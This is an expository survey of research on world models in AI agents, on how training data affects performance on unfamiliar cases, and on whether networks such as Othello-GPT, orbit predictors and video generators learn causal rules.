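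### Hidden states and actions with consequences

A car's cameras don't show the whole state of the world, because there may be a cyclist behind a parked van. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. For both, the proof requires that the agent fail less than half the time. An agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the red and green buttons by tossing a coin, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

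Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each needing only two alternatives, such as the door opening several times in a row or staying shut several times in a row. For perfect agents that don't choose at random, the error then falls roughly as $(\log n)/n$, which is faster than in the original theorem.

Cifuentes points out that the result for hidden states is odd because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without realising it. To reach the goals in the proof, it can press the right button and then move at random until it happens to succeed. It needs knowledge only to choose the button. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not always need to know the hidden world. He adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be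 quick. The extension is mathematically sound, but we can infer little from it about a car that must respond promptly to a hidden cyclist.

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the 2024 theorem, proving that adapting to shifts requires a causal model even when the agent's actions affect its environment. Their workshop paper illustrates this with a sprinkler controller whose goal is to keep the grass wet without wasting water. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass.

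The workshop version makes demanding assumptions. The agent must be perfect, and the observer must already know which variables the agent's action affects directly and how. In the sprinkler example, the observer could recover the link between month and rain but would need to know beforehand how watering wets the grass. The immediate effects of its own actions are among the most important things for an agent to know, but the proof assumes the observer already knows them. The number of steps in the method also grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 30 yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations of values.

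### Whether the agent uses the model

An agent may not use a model to make its choices, even if an observer can extract one from them. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* raises this objection to the 2024 theorem. Its writer praises the result but considers the term "world model" misleading, because it suggests that the agent consults an internal representation of the world, while the theorem concerns only behaviour. The post compares the theorem with a classic result in economics that derives a utility function, a numerical measure of preferences, from a person's bets. Nobody takes that result to mean that the person has such a function in their head and calculates with it.

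Richens and colleagues concede that their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, "not its specific use". They mean that the policy contains all the information needed to write the model down. A giant table listing the best action for every goal would meet that standard. Li and colleagues denied that a table of tic-tac-toe moves has a model of the game, so by their test the giant table would contain no world model.

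The number of possible goals is a reason to doubt that real agents work like lookup tables. A world with 20 states and five actions has 100 state-action pairs, and any set of them can serve as a sub-goal. That makes $2^{100}$ sub-goals, or about $10^{30}$, without counting sequences of them. An agent that could pursue all of them would have to compute its answers from something much smaller, and a model of the world is an obvious candidate. But this argument is not part of the proof, which uses only a small selection of goals, few enough for a table to cover in a world of that size.

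The difference matters when an agent faces a goal or a shift outside the set it has mastered. An observer who has extracted the model can compute a good response. An agent that consults such a model may also do so, but one that works from a lookup table cannot.

Another objection in the post is that the agent in the 2024 theorem learns about each shift from outside the world, whereas a real car has to notice a flood through its own sensors. Richens and Everitt can reply that their conclusion also holds for an agent that works out the shift for itself, provided its regret stays low. But a car that can't tell that the road has flooded won't have low regret, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

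### What the training data must contain

Both theorems concern agents that already perform well. Richens and Everitt think that training across many environments gives a system an incentive to learn a causal model, since it can't generalise without one. They add that this incentive isn't enough, because a system can't learn the causal model if its training data don't determine which model is correct.

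The fleet records fit two causal models of wipers and stopping distance. A system with low regret under every local intervention would have to respond correctly when somebody switches on the wipers in dry weather, so its policy would show which model is right. Since the records don't contain that information, no training method can reliably get it from them. A system could still get it right through a lucky guess or a correct built-in assumption.

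The theorem therefore turns Pearl's point about passive data into a limit on what training can achieve. Richens and Everitt say that adapting to new data involves a hidden problem of causal discovery. Data from the new setting can help solve it, even if the data is unlabelled. For instance, if a disease causes a symptom, a change in the prevalence of the disease will also change the prevalence of the symptom. If the symptom instead causes the disease, a change that acts only on the disease will not affect the prevalence of the symptom.

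If every sufficiently general agent already contains a world model, its designers don't have to supply a separate one. Zhu notes that a single system can learn both to predict the world and to act in it. People still sometimes use the 2025 result to justify building world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which introduces a language model that simulates the environments AI agents work in, cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need one. The practical case for a separate model rests instead on other advantages that Richens and colleagues list, such as learning from less data and being easier to inspect.

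The theorem doesn't establish what present systems contain, because it requires low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable, and no driving system or medical program has shown anything close to that. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to contain part of the causal model, but they don't prove how large a part. An agent that faces only a few mild shifts may need very little of it. The most accurate models in Nastl and Hardt's tests, for instance, had no information about which features were causes.

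## Does more data reduce failures on unfamiliar cases?

The theorems about world models assume an agent that already copes with unfamiliar situations, so only experiments can show whether more data produces one. A useful experiment changes the amount or variety of the training data, keeps everything else as similar as possible, and measures error on cases unlike those in training. It also measures error on ordinary cases as a control, because a system that improves on those usually improves on unfamiliar cases too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Lower error on unfamiliar cases may therefore reflect only general improvement.

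### Rare objects

Much of the controlled evidence comes from studies of CLIP, an image network that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned to match images with their captions from 400 million examples. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the closest match. Newer models have long outperformed CLIP, but academic groups can train a small version in a few days on eight graphics processors, so they can test the effect of changing the training data.

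Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, occur in five collections of captioned images, the largest with about 400 million. They counted an image only if the concept was in both the caption and the picture. Then they compared the counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models on each concept. If $f$ is the number of matching images, the results roughly followed

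$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f.$$

Each tenfold increase in $f$ therefore adds the same number of percentage points, $b$. If $b$ were 10, going from 40 to 70 percent would take a thousand times as many pictures. The pattern remained when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images.

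However, this compares different concepts, and nobody measured how accuracy on a single concept changed as pictures of it were added. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small snakes. If so, part of the slope comes from difficulty rather than the number of pictures, and extra pictures of wormsnakes would help even less than the formula suggests.

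Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake, eggnog and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

The same things tend to be rare in every collection. Udandarao and colleagues compared four image collections and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97 in their concept frequencies, even though the images had been gathered and filtered in different ways. Another crawl of the web would contain much the same rare objects in similar proportions. A crawl ten times larger would contain about ten times as many wormsnakes, which by the formula would add another $b$ points.

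### Thirty-two rooms

A household robot meets an unfamiliar case whenever it enters a new home. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations by people using a hand-held gripper. The two main tasks were pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Robots learned to imitate the demonstrations, and testers scored the robots' performance from 0 to 1 in places and with objects that were not in the training data.

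In the main experiment, the demonstrations came from 32 environments, each with its own bottle or mouse. Lin and colleagues trained on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 of them and also varied the number of demonstrations in each. The shortfall from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of environments. Adding demonstrations in the same environments stopped helping at about 50 per environment, or 400 in total with 8 environments, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32.

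With 32 environments and 50 demonstrations in each, robots also learned to fold towels and unplug chargers. Four people collected the data for those two tasks in one afternoon. Success rates on the four tasks ranged from 85 to 92.5 percent in eight new environments. However, Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 environments, about 37 times the number that produced a score of 0.93. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to six points, and they did not test it.

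Thirty-two environments were enough only because the robot's visual network had already learned from a large collection of images. When Lin and colleagues trained the same network from scratch, it scored 0.03 on pouring water instead of 0.90. The new places were also ordinary, much like further draws from the training distribution. They were therefore rare cases, and a flooded kitchen would have been a harder test.

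### Sketches and photographs

CLIP became well known for coping with pictures that defeated earlier networks. Networks trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by nearly the same procedure, while CLIP lost 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. Their measure was effective robustness,

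$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ImageNet-trained network with the same ordinary accuracy. A network that scores 45 percent on sketches when the expected figure is 14 has an effective robustness of 31 points.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in the number and source of its training images, its use of captions, the phrases it used in testing and its training objective. To isolate the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some networks on this text and others on the usual class labels for the same pictures. Neither group was much more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks.

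Next they took 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP does become robust and trained a network on the images alone. They then fine-tuned it on class labels, which they got by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on shifted tests, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 for CLIP. So the robustness came from the images, and the captions hardly mattered. The number of images hardly mattered either, since Miller and colleagues had already found that more data of the same kind improves accuracy on shifted tests only as much as the gain on the original test predicts.

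Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to more diverse images. Their experiments show that the source of the images matters, but they didn't vary diversity by itself. A simpler possible explanation is that the web contains many pictures like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They combined ImageNet with 200 million images from LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, then removed every image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was.

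After 8.3 million images that closely matched the test sketches were removed from the training data, a retrained CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. That was still far above the 14 percent or so expected of an ImageNet-trained network, so the close matches accounted for only about 15 percent of CLIP's advantage. But millions of other sketches and paintings remained in the data. A network that has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats only has to combine a familiar subject with a familiar style to recognise a sketch of a dog.

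A year later, some of the same researchers removed the style itself from the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained programs to separate photographs from renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and the like). This gave them 57 million photographs. They trained one CLIP network on the photographs and others on equally large sets that included renditions.

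| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The sorting program was about 98 percent precise, so roughly a million of the 57 million "photographs" may have been something else. A network trained on no renditions could therefore have scored lower than 17.8 percent on them.

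Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images. At every size, the photographs-only network reached about 40 percent of the accuracy of the network trained on a random sample on most rendition tests. Adding photographs improved its accuracy on renditions, but no faster than adding randomly sampled images improved the other network's, so it never caught up. A sketch's style is unlike anything in the photographs-only network's training data, so a sketch is closer to an out-of-range case than to a recombined one.

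"In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization" concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". That fairly describes the benchmark scores, but a designer who wants a network to recognise sketches can include some in the training data. Photographs also helped with sketches and other renditions, since networks that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them.

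### New combinations

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* left open how much CLIP gains from seeing *other* objects in the test style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP can recombine familiar objects and styles, but only weakly, and that the result depends on which classes the training data include in the test style. Adding only classes that were not possible answers in the test brought accuracy much closer to the best achievable, but it stayed below that of networks that had seen the tested classes in the test style.

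*-CFQ* (2020) tested whether larger training sets help a program that translates questions into database queries handle new combinations of known parts. Here too, more data kept helping, but new combinations remained a challenge at every training size. Language models have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to carry out commands made up of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The largest vocabulary had six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, for 180 possible commands, and the smallest had four, four and three, for 48. In each case, the robots trained on a third of the commands. They did about equally well on the commands they had trained on with either vocabulary, but their success rate on the other commands was 85.1 percent with the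 largest vocabulary and 29 percent with the smallest.

Variety is a plausible reason for the improvement. Each verb occurs in about ten commands in the 60-command training set but only about four in the 16-command set, and seeing a verb in more commands could help a robot separate its meaning from that of the other words. But the larger vocabulary also came with almost four times as many training commands, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of amount, and it is also tiny. Still, performance improved as the number of possible combinations rose, whereas a learner that had to memorise each combination separately would be expected to do worse.

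### Materials unlike the training data

Neural networks can predict a material's properties from its atoms and structure. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) compared a wide range of tests that would ordinarily count as out of distribution. Many of the easy ones consisted mainly of materials inside the region that the training data already cover, as measured by the features used to represent them. On those tests, error fell with more data as a scaling curve predicts.

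On materials outside that region, greater scale improved predictions only marginally or made them worse. This is the clearest evidence that a scaling curve measured on familiar cases may not hold for unfamiliar ones. It also means that a benchmark's "out of distribution" label is a poor guide to whether more data will help. As with CLIP and sketches, one has to check what the training data contain.

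### Ten million rows

In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) help to explain how more data can do harm. They assembled eight large prediction tasks from tables of data on cooking times, deliveries, routes, weather, financial markets, flight delays, bank fraud and web search. For each task they trained on 10,000 rows, then kept doubling up to as many as ten million. The out-of-distribution test rows came from a later period than the training rows in seven tasks, and from a different group of queries in the search task. The ordinary test used rows held back from the training data.

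On most tasks, error on the shifted test fell as training data increased, often up to the largest training set. Rubachev and colleagues fitted scaling curves of the form $c + a\,n^{-b}$ and obtained these exponents $b$ for three of the tasks. The last column is calculated from $2^{1/b}$.

| Task | Exponent $b$ | Data needed to halve the error above $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | 0.34 | 8 times as much |
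| Weather | 0.18 | 43 times as much |
| Flight delays | 0.10 | About 1,100 times as much |

However, these gains depended on how the researchers chose the final model. Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a held-back sample, called a validation set. When Rubachev and colleagues chose neural networks using later data, performance on the shifted test generally held steady or improved as the training set grew. Using validation data from the training period made little difference with smaller training sets. From about a million rows, the networks for weather, flight delays and cooking times got worse on the shifted test while still improving on the ordinary one, although decision-tree methods were less affected.

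This is probably because a large network with plenty of data can learn fine details of the old period that no longer hold in the new one. Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 small networks of different sizes to see what size worked best. Larger networks did better on the ordinary test, and their advantage grew with the amount of data, but on the shifted test, going beyond about 100,000 adjustable values helped little. Developers who use an ordinary validation set to choose a network's size will therefore tend to pick one larger than is useful on the shifted test.

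The next tests used larger shifts. For flight delays, the training data came only from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and the test data came from 2024. Between 5,000 and 40,000 flights from 2023 were available to help the models adapt. An ordinary network used those flights only to choose its best version. TabPFN v3.5, a pretrained model that reads examples as part of its input, received them as extra examples.

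The recent rows greatly improved TabPFN's predictions, but they still got worse as the number of old rows grew. The same happened on restricted versions of the weather and cooking tasks. The ordinary network generally stayed stable or improved with more old rows, and it performed about as well with 5,000 recent rows as with 40,000. A few thousand rows from the new conditions can therefore determine whether a much larger set of old rows helps.

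These tests probably mix several kinds of unfamiliar case, because the number of flights changed after the pandemic and the causes of delay may have changed too. They come closest here to a controlled test of changed mechanisms, but they can't show how much of the deterioration comes from changes in those mechanisms.

### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can learn something new on the spot. It consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9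 percent in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The two set-ups differ in their harness, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models.

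GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on the same day with a different harness, so more training data can't have caused that part of the improvement. Better memory during the game explains it. The model had already learned enough in training to get a nearly perfect score, but with the Standard harness it lost track of too much of what it had worked out. However, OpenAI designed the second harness's context-management features, and they may suit its own model particularly well.

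The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent is harder to explain. Developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize recognises scores only on a hidden test set, which should rule out memorised examples. But training on thousands of similar games would still help, just as sketches of cats helped CLIP with sketches of dogs after researchers had removed the closest matches. We can't tell from published scores how much of this training a model has had.

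Practice on a few known games would not have been enough for a model to do well on unfamiliar ones, at least in the spring. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a known game with a harness that people had built for that game, but 0 percent on an unfamiliar game, according to The Decoder. Whatever GPT-6 Astra learned in training must be more general, because it did well on hidden games with a harness that was not specific to any of them.

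The other possible explanation is better reasoning during the test. A player who doesn't know a game's rules can try an action, see what happens and revise a guess, and so gets new data from every game. In the harness result, the model did much better when it could build on its earlier reasoning, which suggests that such reasoning matters a great deal. Models may have learned to experiment this way in training, in which case practice and reasoning are parts of the same explanation. But the models differ in size, data and training method, so we can't tell from their scores how much practice and reasoning each contributed.

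ARC-AGI-3 also differs from the other tests in letting the system gather data after the rules have changed. A car in a new traffic arrangement may not be able to try several responses, because a wrong one could cause a crash.

### Results for the four kinds of case

| Kind of unfamiliar case | What more data did | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Helped, but slowly. More varied data helped much more than repetition. | Udandarao and colleagues on rare objects; Lin and colleagues on new environments |
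| Recombined | Helped when the data showed the parts in many other combinations, but usually left a gap. | Mayilvahanan and colleagues on sketches; *-CFQ* on questions; *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* on commands |
| Out of range | More of the same data helped a little, not at all, or did harm. Examples from the missing range helped a lot. | Mayilvahanan and colleagues on photographs and renditions; *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* |
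| Changed mechanism | More old data helped in some cases and did harm in others. A small amount of new data often decided which. Models improved greatly on games where they could gather new data themselves, for reasons that are hard to separate. | Rubachev and colleagues on tables with mixed shifts; ARC Prize on unfamiliar games |

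## Do networks trained only on data learn the causes?

A network may do well on unfamiliar cases because it has learned how the situation works, or because it has learned shortcuts that happen to give the right answer. Error rates alone rarely distinguish these explanations. Researchers have therefore looked for world models more directly, either by reading and changing a network's internal values or by testing it on tasks where shortcuts would fail. They mostly use small artificial worlds, such as board games, because they know the true rules and can check a network against them.

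### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. Each move was written as one of 60 symbols, and the data did not indicate that the symbols stood for squares or which squares were next to each other.

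The network learned to continue new games, and its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still 0.02 percent.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's internal activations. At the best layer it misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for a network with random weights. A simpler, linear probe misclassified more than 20 percent. However, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe works if it classifies squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead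 of black, white or empty. Othello-GPT therefore arguably meets the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed, which requires that a simple function can recover the state of the world from the activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and reported up to 99 percent accuracy in recovering the board.

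A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board. They ran Othello-GPT on part of a game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because otherwise those layers partly restored the old board. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so the network passes the test if its predictions match the legal moves on the edited board rather than those on the real one.

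If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without editing. Each illegal move displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 cases.

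Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. The network's predictions averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 without editing. Such boards can't occur in the training data, so the network can't have learned the right moves for them one by one. It had learned something closer to the rule, at least for boards that differ from a real one by a single disc. The edits also show that this small network uses the world model that an observer can extract from it, whereas the theorems about general agents leave open whether a system does so.

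### Taxi routes and detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a less favourable result. They trained networks on New York taxi routes to produce directions one turn at a time. The networks gave good directions between places that were not paired in the training data, but the street map implied by those directions was incoherent.

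One of the tests uses pairs of different routes that end at the same corner. The same onward routes are possible after both, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations. A network trained on random routes passed 100 percent of the time when the researchers compared only the next turn, but 50 percent of the time when they also compared longer continuations. The next turn is a weak check in a city of regular blocks because many corners allow the same few turns.

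Detours can show whether a network has learned the street map. The researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one and let it continue. A driver with a map can find a new route from there, but a network that relies on familiar sequences of turns gets lost.

They also tried detours on the Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games still made almost no illegal moves, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Its error rate without detours was already much higher, at 5.17 percent, and the best probe was wrong about 9.4 percent of its squares. The two networks had the same design and the same task, so the difference must come from the games they were trained on.

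### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and applies to problems that Kepler's finding could not address. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that has learned to predict orbits has also learned Newton's law.

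They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Then they fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it a little further on a new task, which was to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the size of that force as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should need very few examples, and its answers should follow the same law in every solar system.

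The network failed on both counts. After training on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then gave it forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. The program found Newton's formula every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

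That comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its own mass, so $m_1$ is hard to infer from a record of positions. But the mass stays constant along an orbit, and the force should still fall with the square of the distance, so missing information about mass can't explain why the formula has no distance in it.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a small number of labelled games, and checked whether a network gave the same answer when different sequences of moves led to the same board. A network of the type used in Othello-GPT, already trained to predict legal moves, did so 70 percent of the time. A network with the same architecture but no earlier training on Othello did so 71 percent of the time, so learning to predict legal moves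 gave no advantage on this task.

The likely reason is the training objective. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one. Predicting legal moves requires only the features of the board that affect them, and training doesn't penalise a network for getting the rest wrong. This is compatible with the editing experiment, because even a probe error of 1.7 percent per square means about one wrong square per board, and a network may use its internal board for the task it was trained on without using it to learn another.

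### From Kepler to Newton

Perhaps the network lacked the right inductive bias. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a problem with how Vafa and colleagues' network received positions. The designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals are therefore as unrelated as those for opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data which intervals are close together.

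After training on 20 billion symbols, the network had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network's internal code for that coordinate's symbol had an $R^2$ of 0.86. A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distances if it can't recover those distances accurately.

More data does help with this. In experiments on a simpler, one-dimensional motion, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall followed

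$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training symbols and $V$ is the number of intervals. By this formula, using a tenth as many intervals is worth about 14 times as much data. With 7,000 intervals, though, the gains slowed markedly as the data grew towards 100 million symbols, while reducing the number to 128 brought a dramatic improvement.

Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then accumulate as it predicts one position after another, but adding random noise to the inputs during training makes it less sensitive to these errors. With both changes, the network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had.

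Getting from Kepler to Newton took one more change, a shorter memory. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position as approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3},$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. Only the present position and the one before it appear in the equation. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can instead fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the most recent positions, its internal values came to represent the gravitational force.

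Both kinds of network can predict familiar orbits, but they should differ on unfamiliar ones. If a second star passes nearby, the planet no longer follows an ellipse, but the force law needs only one more term. The reply supports the view that inductive bias can matter more than the amount of data, and shows that the bias need not include the law itself. A limit on memory is a very general assumption, but it isn't always the right one. A self-driving car that kept only the last two frames would lose track of a cyclist who had just passed behind a van. Somebody still has to choose the assumption, and Liu and colleagues could do so because they knew Newton's equation. Their test orbits were also idealised, with exact positions and one sun of fixed mass.

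### Copying the nearest case

Video generators are a harder test because they must identify the objects from pixels. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In the simplest videos, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The generator receives the first three frames and produces the rest, and it passes if the ball keeps its initial speed.

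To test recombined cases, the researchers used scenes in which several objects fall and collide. Each scene contained four of eight object types, which gives 70 possible combinations. They reserved ten of these for testing, and people judged whether the resulting videos were physically plausible.

| Test | What increased | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar speeds and sizes | From 30,000 videos and a small network to 3 million and a large one | Error in speed fell from 0.022 to 0.012; measurement alone accounts for 0.010 |
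| Speeds or sizes out of range | From 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos, medium network | Error in speed was 0.433, then 0.328, then 0.358 |
| New combinations of objects | From 6 to 30 to 60 combinations in training | Implausible videos fell from 67% to 18% to 10% |

The large network did no better at speeds outside the training range. With 3 million videos, its error there was 0.427, about 36 times its error at speeds within the range.

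Training on a greater variety of combinations made a great difference to the recombined cases. The six original combinations already included every pair of object types, so a network that had learned how each pair interacts could in principle have handled all 70, but it still produced implausible videos of most new combinations. The number of videos rose along with the number of combinations, from 600,000 to 6 million, but the rate of implausible videos for *familiar* combinations stayed at 2 or 3 percent, so the network already had enough examples of each kind of scene but too few kinds. Size mattered too, since a smaller network trained on the same 60 combinations produced implausible videos of new ones 24 percent of the time.

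Kang and colleagues describe the generators' behaviour out of range as "case-based", meaning that a generator imitates the most similar training video instead of applying a general rule. In one experiment, they trained a generator only on fast balls and then showed it slow ones, which sped up in the videos it generated. When the training data also included mirror images of the videos, so that fast balls moved in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. A generator that had matched the slow ball to a mirrored video would produce this reversal, which no law of motion would explain.

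They also worked out which features most affect what the generator treats as similar. After training on red balls and blue squares, the generator was given a blue ball and turned it into a blue square. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 such tests. Further comparisons ranked the features, from most to least influential, as colour, size, speed and shape.

Copying the nearest case can still work between training cases that are close enough together. When Kang and colleagues left a wide gap in the middle of the training speeds, balls that started at speeds in the gap drifted towards the training speeds on one side or the other. With a narrower gap, most of them moved correctly. For collisions, the generator did well on pairs of speeds inside the convex hull of the training pairs and badly on pairs outside it. The hull predicted performance better here than it does for photographs,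 because only two speeds mattered.

### Books as hammers and sponges as knives

These generators were tiny by current standards. Commercial ones train on far more varied video, and two benchmarks from 2026 test them on less ordinary events. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 80 everyday tasks with its usual tool, two unusual tools that would work and two that could not. For example, a heavy book can drive in a nail, but a sponge can't cut a carrot. To pass, a generator has to show the nail going in and the carrot staying whole. The table gives the percentage of checks on the interaction and its outcome that human annotators judged each model to have passed when the prompt did not reveal the outcome.

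| Model | Usual tool | Unusual tool that works | Tool that can't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana-2 (images) | 78% | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-Image-1 (images) | 75% | 52% | 48% |
| Sora-2 (video) | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Veo-3.1 (video) | 80% | 47% | 42% |

These cases recombine familiar tools and tasks, and the scores fall by 20 points or more. *TAILOR* attributes this to memorised patterns such as "hammer and nail". But when the prompt stated the outcome, Sora-2 scored 46 percent and Veo 45 percent on unusual tools, about the same as without it. If the two video models had only lacked the knowledge to predict the outcome, stating it should have helped. Part of the difficulty must therefore lie in producing an unusual scene, so the scores are a poor measure of how much physics the models have learned.

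*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing causal knowledge, because it pairs a real frame from a driving or robot recording with two prompts that differ in a single physical detail. In one pair, a grey van drives alongside the camera car, which either accelerates or brakes hard. Neither prompt specifies which vehicle ends up ahead. A model passes if its two videos differ as physics predicts while the surroundings stay the same.

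Grok Imagine, the best of nine models, passed 51.7 percent of the checks on 319 pairs, while four open-source models averaged about 28 percent. Models may be improving, since Seedance 2.0 scored 41.8 percent and Seedance 1.5 scored 32.4 percent. Another AI model judged the results and agreed with people on 82 percent of decisions, almost as often as people agreed with each other.

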